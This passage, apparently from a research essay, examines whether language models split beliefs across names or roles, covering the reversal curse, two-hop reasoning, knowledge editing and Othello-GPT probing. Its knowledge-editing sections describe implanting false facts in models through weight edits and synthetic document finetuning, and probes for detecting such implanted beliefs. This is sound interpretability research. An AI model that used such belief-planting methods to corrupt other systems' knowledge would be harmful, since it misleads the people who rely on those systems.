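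Wang and Sun first tested whether the standard design could learn reversal by training small models from scratch on artificial facts, with a single learned vector for each entity instead of a name. The training data gave facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about another group in only one direction, and the models were tested on the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right entity first and 0.5 means always ranking it second. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-word name and trained models to predict the words, accuracy on the missing direction was 0.0 per cent.

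They suspected that names caused a further problem, which they call entanglement. A model can't directly adjust its representation of Mary Stone. It can only adjust the weights that compute this representation from her name, and it uses the same weights for other names. Let *a* and *b* be the representations of two entities, and let α and β be the patterns of neuron activity from which one layer computes them. If *L* is the error that training tries to reduce and η is the size of a training step, then the change in *a* is approximately

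Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(α·β) ∂*L*/∂*b*.

The first term is the change that would reduce the error for *a*. The second is a change meant for *b*, and its size depends on α·β, the overlap between the two patterns. If "Mary Stone" and "Mary Stern" produce overlapping patterns, learning about one woman will also disturb the model's representation of the other.

To separate these causes, Wang and Sun changed the model in two ways. First, they made it predict a representation instead of a word. In this design, adapted from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the model has to predict the vector that its own lower layers produce when they read "Mary Stone", and distinguish it from the vectors for other entities. The representation of Mary as an answer must therefore match the representation of Mary as a subject. Second, they replaced part of the name-reading layers with a memory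 layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, so that different names share hardly any units.

| Predicts the representation used for reading | Keeps names separate | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails |
| Yes | No | Partly succeeds, less so in deeper models |
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds best |

Keeping names apart helped only when the model also had to use matching representations for the two roles. Without the memory layer, deeper models' scores fell to near zero when each first or last name belonged to 20 entities. Widening the ordinary layers gave the name-reading part almost as many weights as the memory layer had but helped only a little, so a shortage of weights doesn't explain the difference.

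These results show that matching the representations can remove the reversal curse in small models with artificial names. They are less direct evidence that mismatched representations cause it in large language models. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to know in advance where the network represented the entities. Their memory layer treats each name as a separate entity, and they say that this would hinder learning when two names stand for one thing. The layer would keep "Mark Twain" apart from "Samuel Clemens", as well as "Mary Stone" from "Mary Stern".

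### When the answer to one question is the subject of the next

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of this song?", a model has to find the singer and then the singer's mother. Researchers call the singer the bridge entity, because she is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. If a model represents her differently in those two roles, it may have learned both facts and still be unable to combine them. Letting it write out its reasoning should help, since the singer's name then becomes part of the input for the second step.

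In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the question that combines them, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. They learned those facts perfectly and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

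Models did better if they had learned the second fact before the experiment. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked it who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it correctly answered about 20 per cent of such questions without writing anything first, compared with about 65 per cent when asked only for the second fact. It also correctly answered some questions that combined two invented facts if the same training document had contained both, but it could then have learned to go straight from Russ to Showing without representing Hay in between.

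Balesni and colleagues suggest much the same cause as Wang and Sun. A model learns Hay's name as an output when it reads about Russ's marriage and as an input when it reads about Hay's birth, and the representation that suits one role may not suit the other. They tried storing the facts about marriages in earlier layers than the facts about births, so that the model could look them up in the right order, but this didn't help. They say they can't explain why a model can combine an invented fact with a familiar one but not with another invented one.

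In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) looked more closely at cases with a familiar bridge. Shi taught three models (7 or 8 billion weights each) new facts, for example that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could recall the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time and the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is, 86 to 91 per cent of the time. They could therefore recall both facts for at least 83 per cent of the questions (97 + 86 − 100), but they answered only about 30 per cent correctly. When the questions relied on the facts the models had held before the change, they answered 51 to 54 per cent correctly.

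Shi then replaced the models' activations at the end of the phrase for "her country" with those from reading "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on fill-in-the-blank questions from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. Activations for the old country or an unrelated one never raised any model above 20 per cent. The models could evidently take the second step if their activations at that phrase represented the right country, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't produced such activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations were closer to those for the new country than to those for the old one in only 38 per cent of the questions, up from 23 per cent before the model learned the new fact.

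Shi's remedy is a training method that pulls the activations at "her country" towards those for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than with the models' original facts. The scoring was generous, since an answer could count as correct even if it also named Japan or the old head of state. When such answers were rejected, accuracy fell to between 45 and 53 per cent, still above the 30 to 37 per cent that the models scored with their original facts.

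The most direct evidence of two representations comes from a variation on this training. Shi pulled the activations towards the vector that makes a model output the word "Japan" and changed nothing else. Accuracy was only 22 or 23 per cent, so the output vector could not substitute for the other vector, although both relate to the same country. But the separation isn't complete. Activations from a point where the model had just read the name and was about to repeat it worked well in Qwen2.5-7B (67 per cent) and moderately well in the other two models. So a model can be in one state that suits both roles, but fine-tuning on a new fact doesn't usually produce that state.

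The order of the steps is less clear. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) took two-step questions that models had answered correctly and decoded the models' activations into names to find the layer where each entity first became readable. At the last word of the question, the final answer became readable in Llama3 at layer 10.1 on average, before the bridge at layer 11.8. In the older model GPT-J, the bridge came first, at layer 7.8, and the answer followed at layer 8.4. Llama3 may therefore reach some answers without first finding the bridge. But the bridge was already readable at an earlier word, around layer 4.6, and Llama3 could have used it from there.

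### What "Bob is Bob" can teach a model

To a person, "Bob is Bob" is as uninformative as "Hesperus is Hesperus". But if a model represents Bob differently as a subject and as an answer, such a sentence might connect the two representations. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports this effect in models trained on artificial data. They were tested on two-step questions, in which the answer to the first step, called the bridge entity, is the subject of the second. The models often learned the two steps using unrelated features, so they couldn't combine them. Adding examples in which each bridge entity led to itself enabled them to answer the questions.

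*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reversal and proved that it works in a simplified one-layer model. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" creates a link from Alice to Bob, but leaves the model equally likely to name any of the wives when asked who Bob's wife is. Self-referring examples add links from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of how complex a table of numbers is.

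A simplified version with four links shows why this helps. Suppose the links from Alice to Bob, Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob all have strength 1. The nuclear norm of the table is √5, or about 2.24, if the link from Bob to Alice has strength 0, and 2 if it has strength 1. Training therefore favours adding the link from Bob to Alice, although no example contained it.

The extra sentences were less effective in a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. Without them the model answered almost no reversed questions correctly, and with them it answered about half. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so they used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, along with "The name of Bob is Bob". The model succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time on one-token names but only 10 per cent on three-token names. It also tended to learn the shortcut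 of copying the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The sentences that worked linked two representations of Alice, but they also showed how "wife" and "husband" are related, so we can't treat them as simply giving the model an identity belief.

### Two beliefs or one that is hard to recall

One interpretation of the reversal curse is that the model has two unlinked mental files on Mary Stone, one for when she is the subject and one for when she is the answer. Another is that it has one belief about the Smiths' marriage but can recall it only by starting from Tom. Similarly, most people have a single belief about the order of the alphabet but can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it.

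The experiments with facts in the prompt count against the first reading as a general description of the model. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact about an invented celebrity in the prompt and asked about it in reverse, GPT-3 answered correctly in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, even in its smallest version. So the model could interpret the reversed question, and it had no general tendency to treat a person as someone else when she changed from subject to object. Pierre, by contrast, would have gone on treating London and Londres as two cities even when considering both of his opinions together.

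The difference is in how a model retrieves the information. Attention can find a fact in the prompt from either name, but a fact in the weights has to become active first. If training stored the fact so that only "Tom Smith" activates it, a question about Mary Stone leaves it inactive. This makes the model more like Jack, who could recall Beatrice Ogden's apartment from her name but not her name from the apartment. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives some support to this reading. According to Wang and Sun, it relates the curse to biases in how language models recall facts.

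People also find backward recall harder, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as the one they found in language models, where learning a fact in one order gave no help with recalling it in the other. A person who can't remember the letter before Q can find it by reciting the alphabet, but a model that can't name Mary Stone's husband would have to guess "Tom Smith" before it could check who his wife was.

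A recognition test, like the one for Jack Back's occupation, would show more about what the model has stored. If the model accepts that Tom Smith is Mary Stone's husband and rejects other men, it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. GPT-3 gave the right name no extra probability, but that doesn't rule out a recall problem, because those questions didn't include the name that would have activated the fact.

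For the file reading to be right, each representation of Mary would also need its own information about her. The vector in the upper layers that makes a model output "Mary Stone" may hold little information that the model could use to answer other questions about her, as Shi's experiment with "Japan" suggests. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model has stored the marriage under Tom and perhaps nothing under Mary. Missing information can't contradict anything, so in most cases of the reversal curse the coherence bound gives no reason to call the model incoherent.

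Shi's two-step questions can produce a real conflict. Suppose a model answers that a woman is a citizen of Japan, but names the head of state of her former country when asked who leads "her country". If it is 97 per cent confident that her country is Japan and 90 per cent confident who Japan's head of state is, the probability axioms require it to be at least 87 per cent confident that this person is her country's head of state. Ignorance of an identity can't excuse the conflict, because the model has just stated that her country is Japan. If it gives the old answer consistently, it is using the new information for one kind of question and the old information for another, as Egan's fragmented thinkers do.

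Some failures are of a different kind. In 25 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning or a similar method, the model named the bridge itself, for example by giving "Japan" as the head of state. It had found the new country but hadn't gone on to name that country's head of state. This is a sign of unfinished reasoning, not of a second belief about which country the woman belongs to.

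Putting the facts in the prompt helps less with two-step questions than with reversal. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences that gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Guessing is right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion weights reached about 50 per cent at best, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that distracting statements could reduce language models to guessing. A model that fails to combine two facts stored in its weights may therefore also fail when both are in the prompt, which suggests a problem with reasoning in one pass as well as with recall.

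A model that overcomes the reversal curse may still not hold a single belief. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had learned to answer reversed questions through training to predict hidden words. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT reached 86.4 per cent accuracy and a version of Gemma trained partly in this way reached 45.0 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored each direction separately.

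Their measurements don't prove that the entries are separate. They compared activations just before the model answered, when it had to produce Daphne Barrington in one case and her film in the other. Even a model with one shared record would need different activations at that point. But if the entries are separate, a model that answers correctly in both directions has stored the fact twice, and later training could change one entry and not the other. The model would then have conflicting beliefs, which a model with the reversal curse lacks.

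## A fact changed under one name and tested under another

To test whether a model stores information separately under two names, researchers can change it under one name and ask about it under the other. Such a change is called knowledge editing. Researchers mostly edit models for practical reasons, such as updating outdated information, but how an edit spreads is also evidence of how the model stores information.

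### Two ways to change what a model holds true

One way to change a fact in a model is to edit its weights directly. The researcher states the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then supplies a new object. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes how this works in AlphaEdit, which it considers state of the art. AlphaEdit treats a table of weights as a store of keys and values. It takes the activations at the last token of the subject's name as the key and adjusts the weights so that this key leads to the new object. If a researcher gives the musician Prince a new sibling this way, the edit should affect answers about Prince Roger Nelson, his full name, only if the model has turned both names into similar activations by the point where the weights were edited.

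The other way is to train the model further on invented documents. Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training. In this method, which they call synthetic document finetuning, nobody chooses which weights will hold the fact or which name will activate it.

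### Prince and Prince Roger Nelson

Early tests of editing mostly checked that a model gave the new answer across several wordings and that unrelated facts stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that other facts should change too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 facts that had recently appeared in Wikidata and 2,000 made-up facts. One of its edits gives Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" and of "the founder of Paisley Park Records", both of which refer to Prince. It should be able to give Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does for a living. It should not forget Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, or change its answer about his mother.

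The researchers applied three weight-editing methods, called MEND, ROME and MEMIT, to models with up to 20 billion weights. Average scores ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Questions that used an alias for the subject were the exception, with at least 86.8 per cent answered correctly in every setting. When a question used a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" instead of the subject's name, edited versions of GPT-2 XL scored 14 to 39 per cent, depending on the method. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", generally worked better than changing the weights. GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 per cent this way.

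The alias result is evidence against a separate store for every name, but it has two weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, which removed any alias that the model already handled poorly, as Pythia did "Jack Back". RippleEdits also doesn't check whether an edit changes the model's answers about other people. The test with Mark Twain's parrot needed this control too, and other benchmarks include it.

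*SUIT* (2025), which introduces a newer editing method of the same name, repeats the test on 100 edits to popular subjects. Its results show an even sharper contrast between aliases and descriptions:

| Method | Subject under an alias | Subject under a description | Facts about the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| SUIT | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 13% | 0% | 26% |

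MEMIT's low alias score probably doesn't show that the model stored its aliases separately. After MEMIT's edits, the model also gave the subject's other, unedited objects (Tyka Nelson, in the Prince example) only 7 per cent of the time, so the edits seem to have done general damage. Comparisons between methods are also less reliable than they look because, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that pass an initial check. In that paper's tests, between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 passed, depending on the method and model, so the scores came from different sets of facts.

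When an edited model fails a test that uses a description, it hasn't necessarily kept its old belief under that description. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 wrong answers from all their tests. After ROME's edits, the model still gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of these cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. In most of these cases, therefore, the edit had disturbed the old answer without replacing it with the new one.

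### Edits whose consequences don't follow

An example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a conflict between two beliefs. The edit changed the creator of the manga *Attack on Titan* from Mathias Currat to Hajime Isayama, and all five methods made the model name Isayama. But when asked the nationality of "Attack on Titan's creator", the model still answered "Swiss" after ROME's edit. After MEMIT's, it said he was Swiss and was born in Oita Prefecture, Japan. The edit amounts to an identity belief, that the creator is Isayama, which the edited model didn't use consistently. This is a single case, however, and the paper uses it to show the advantages of its own method, with which the model answered correctly.

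It is often hard to say what a model should believe after an edit, because that depends on everything else it believes. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for example, it is unclear which country they would be from. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, avoided this problem by inventing a world simple enough that they could calculate the answer. They trained a small model (83 million weights) on sentences about facts such as people's schools and jobs, and calculated the credences that an ideal reasoner would form from the same sentences. They then changed facts such as where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In their world, this change made it more likely that she was a politician than a Hollywood producer.

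When an edit should have changed a related answer like this one, the model gave the new fact 100 per cent of the time but the right related answer only 1 per cent of the time. In the Coates example, it gave a high probability to the sentence about her new university but not to the same sentence followed by "is true". A larger model might do better, because this one had never properly learned what words such as "and" and "not" mean, and its probabilities were incoherent even before the edit.

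### Measuring how deeply a model believes a new fact

A person can repeat a claim without believing it, and presumably a model can too. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They inserted 24 false facts, mostly into Llama 3.3 70B, and compared AlphaEdit and document finetuning with putting the claim in the prompt. The facts ranged from plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival tour) to absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square).

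Their first measure, generality, is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. After training a model to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. To measure the second, robustness, they either told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. For the third, they tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified the new claim as true.

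Prompting did well on generality and on these ordinary probes, but models often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It was at a disadvantage because its designers meant it for single statements, so the researchers had to break each story into many of them. Document finetuning did well on all three measures except with the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning made little difference, and models rarely switched from one claim to the other while reasoning.

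Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, inserting 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model. They trained new probes to separate the inserted falsehoods from truths, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have detected some quirk of the invented documents, so their success does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Ordinary truth probes have the opposite weakness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

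Some of the new beliefs guided only part of a model's behavior. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. This looks like fragmentation, since it involves no second name or mistaken identity.

None of the three measures uses a second name for the same thing. In the closest test they report, Slocum and colleagues trained models only on English documents, then asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave answers based on the false fact as often as in English. The new information was therefore not tied to English wording, although a translated question may still contain a name the model easily recognises.

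In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same depth of belief without training a new model for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its documents, aiming to make the model believe whatever the tag contained. On simple questions about new facts, the original model used the fact without mentioning the prompt 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The beliefs were weaker under challenge than those from ordinary document finetuning.

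Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did, which suggests that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claim. But a belief that depends on a tag may affect the model only when the tag is present.

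### A worked example

Suppose a model has credence 0.97 that Prince is Prince Roger Nelson, and credence 0.04 that Nicholas Carminowe is his sibling, whichever name is used. A researcher inserts the sibling claim into the model using only the name "Prince". The model's credence that Carminowe is Prince's sibling rises to 0.92, but its credence that Carminowe is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling stays at 0.04. These numbers are invented for illustration.

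The two credences now differ by 0.88, but the coherence bound allows a difference of at most 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. With the other two credences unchanged, the model could become coherent by raising its credence under the full name to at least 0.89 or by lowering its credence in the identity to 0.12 or less.

The researcher has to ask about the identity again after the edit, because the edit may have changed the model's opinion of it. If the model now thinks that Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are different people, its answers are as coherent as Pierre's. She should also measure all three credences in the same way. Hase and colleagues note that a model can express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing that it is 80 per cent sure, and an edit may change one without changing the other.

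### What a failure to spread can prove

Before the edit, the model in this example gave the same answers under both names. It might have had one store of information about Prince or two that agreed, and more questions would not necessarily have shown which. The edit provides causal evidence. If the researcher changes what the model uses to answer questions about Prince, and its answers about Prince Roger Nelson stay the same, those answers don't depend on what the researcher changed. The model then uses separate stores for the two names, at least for this fact and after this edit.

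But the edit may have created the separation. Suppose both names originally led to one store. AlphaEdit might leave that store intact and add a new association that only the activations for "Prince" trigger. The model would then give two different answers, although it held only one belief before the edit. To test whether separate stores already existed, the researcher could instead try to remove the original fact under "Prince" and check whether the model can still recall it under the full name. Even if it can, she might only have blocked the route from "Prince" to a shared store.

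An edit that does spread is easier to interpret. If a change keyed to "Prince" also changes the answer for "Prince Roger Nelson", but not for other musicians, the two names must have had something in common at the point of the edit. The high alias scores in RippleEdits are therefore some evidence that models often bring familiar aliases together, though there was no check that the answers for other people stayed the same.

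Hase and colleagues question whether a few training steps that make one phrase more likely amount to revising a belief. Models learn from fixed collections of text, and nothing in that process requires them to revise their beliefs sensibly when they meet something new. When a change made under one name fails to spread to another, the editing method may therefore be at fault, and the failure may be weak evidence of how the model organised its unedited beliefs.

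### Is further training close to ordinary learning?

Document finetuning offers a reply to this objection, because it works in the same way as the training that gave the model most of its information. The researcher doesn't pick out one name's activations and attach an answer to them. So if she trained a model on documents that mentioned only "Prince", and it still gave the old answer when asked about him by his full name, we would have better reason to think that models also separate names when they learn normally. The plausible facts that the specially trained probes missed support this reply, because they had apparently come to resemble ordinary knowledge.

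The resemblance has limits. A normal collection of text doesn't contain 40,000 documents repeating one claim. In some versions of the procedure, a model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio could bring up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common but didn't quite eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning on individual false facts also made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a truth probe separated true from false statements in an 8-billion-weight model by an average of 0.88 before training. That difference fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training, depending on which of three false facts was used.

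Models also seem to learn from these documents without judging whether to trust them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A sensible person would have discounted the documents, so training on them poorly imitates how people revise their beliefs. It may still be a fair imitation of how language models learn, since their original training also rewards them for predicting false text.

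Most of what a better test would need already exists. *UniEdit* (2025), a later benchmark, asks about an edited subject under an alias and separately tests whether the edited model can recognize that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A researcher could train a model on documents that change a fact about a person under only one of his names, then run both tests on it. She would need to confirm beforehand that the model could identify him by the other name, and train a second model on documents that used both names. If only the first model gave the old answer under the missing name, while still recognizing that both names belonged to one man, the split would have come from how it had learned the fact, rather than from an edit aimed at one name.

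## A board square represented as black and as mine

The earlier cases involved two names, wordings or languages for one thing. Othello-GPT, a small network that reads and produces only lists of moves in the board game Othello, has no words for the discs on the board. Researchers can still describe how it represents a disc in two ways, either as black or as belonging to the player whose turn it is. They tried the first description before the second, but the second fits better.

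### Recovering the board from a list of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. One move can change discs several squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

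Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or any indication that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another version trained on games that used only three of the four possible first moves did almost as well (0.02 per cent).

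The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

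But the probe was nonlinear, so it might have computed the board itself rather than found it in the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The interventions made that less likely, but they didn't show how the network itself represented the board.

### Relabelling the squares

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he found a simpler form of the representation. One unit in the network seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Since the players alternate, the unit was responding to the same pattern each time, with the player to move holding E2 and the opponent holding D1.

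Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player who moves next. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", their linear probe never exceeded 75.0 per cent, while a nonlinear one reached 98.7 per cent.

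The new labels also made interventions simpler. To change a disc's owner, the researchers added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02 errors per position. The researchers also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, which normally meant the moves of one player.

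### Three moves in both descriptions

A short opening shows how the two descriptions differ. Letters mark the rows and numbers the columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays F4, which turns E4 black. White plays F5, which turns E5 white. Black plays E6, which turns E5 black again.

| Last move | Player to move | Disc on F4 | Disc on E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
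| Black F4 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| White F5 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| Black E6 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

The disc on F4 stays black while its label alternates between "mine" and "yours". The disc on E5 changes colour twice but stays "yours", because the turn passes to the other player each time the disc is flipped.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" or "yours". A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The product *mt* is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

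A linear probe can't compute this product from *m* and *t*. It can only calculate a score *am* + *bt* + *k* and answer "black" when the score is above zero. The two ways of being black require

*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0,

which add up to 2*k* > 0. The two ways of being white require

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0,

which add up to 2*k* < 0. No choice of *a*, *b* and *k* satisfies all four.

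A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda speculates that the original nonlinear probe did so. His other results fit this explanation. When he trained a linear probe only on odd moves or only on even ones, so that it was always the same player's turn, it read the colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other moves if he reversed its answers.

Whether a move is odd- or even-numbered doesn't always show whose turn it is, because a player with no legal move has to pass. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes that the network's input doesn't mark passes. The network still predicted a legal move 98.67 per cent of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. A network that only counted moves would often predict moves for the wrong player, so this is some evidence that the network works out whose turn it is from the game.

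### What later studies confirmed and qualified

The result has held up well in Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the relative labels worked even in a single-layer network. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules and could again read "mine", "yours" and "empty" with linear probes. A probe trained on one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probe.

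In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) also reached 99 per cent accuracy with relative labels, but questioned whether the network stores a separate direction for every square and label. They reproduced the linear probes' 192 directions from one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared rule for combining them. The linear directions may therefore be by-products of a more structured representation, in which the same label vector applies to every square.

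Garg asked how much of the board a classifier could get right without working out which discs had turned over. He gave it a summary of each game, including who had placed each disc and how long ago, and compared its accuracy with that of probes on the released network:

| Probe and labels | Probe accuracy | Accuracy without turning discs over |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.5% | 80% |
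| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89.2% | 80% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 98.6% | 81% |

Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, which may explain why his nonlinear probe did worse than theirs. With relative labels, the linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. With absolute labels, it did worse than the baseline, so its score of 74.5 per cent is no evidence that the network represents colour itself.

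Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board state. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network updates its board representation and then uses it to find legal moves. The network may instead use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Interventions on the board representation still changed its late-game predictions, so the shortcuts don't seem to replace the representation entirely.

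The network's behavior also depends on its training games. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, although both led to the same board. This looks more like a Frege case than anything in the version trained on random games. But Cao and colleagues think a network of this kind is probably memorizing patterns in the sequences. If so, it may not represent the position at all, and therefore may not have two beliefs about it.

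Chess offers less evidence about the choice of labels. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that linear probes can read piece locations from language models trained on chess games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses probes with absolute labels, so a white knight is labelled white regardless of whose turn it is. Success with such a probe would be weaker evidence of how the network itself labels pieces than it would be in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour and the network therefore has less to work out.

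### How the choice of labels misled the probes

Li and colleagues labeled the squares of an Othello board the way most people would. Their linear probe failed because those labels didn't match the network's representation, but the failure looked like evidence that the representation was complicated. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing until the researcher has tried other labels. A probe trained on Bogdan and Lindsey's current-entity slot could similarly have missed the traits in the prior-entity slot.

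The nonlinear probe's success was also misleading, because the probe could convert the network's labels into the researchers' own. Interventions on single positions could not show which labels the network used either. When Black is to move, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so both methods of intervention worked about equally well. The better evidence is that one fixed "mine" direction works whichever player is to move, whereas a "black" direction would have to reverse every turn.

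### Whether "mine" works like "I"

The word "I" refers to whoever uses it, and the network's "mine" refers to the discs of whoever moves next. In Perry's terms, the network can be in the same state about F4 whether Black or White is to move, although the state represents a different fact each time. In both cases, the state has the same effect on the output, which is that the disc counts as one that can help trap the opponent's discs. This is efficient because the legal moves stay the same if we swap both the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, so one set of rules works for both players.

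The changing labels don't make the network incoherent. Suppose it has credence 0.99 that F4 is "mine" when Black is to move, and 0.01 one move later, when White is. The difference of 0.98 doesn't break the coherence bound, because "mine" means belonging to Black on the first move and belonging to White on the second. Both credences mean that F4 is almost certainly black. At any one position, "mine" together with whose turn it is carries the same information as "black", so the network doesn't have two separate beliefs that could conflict.

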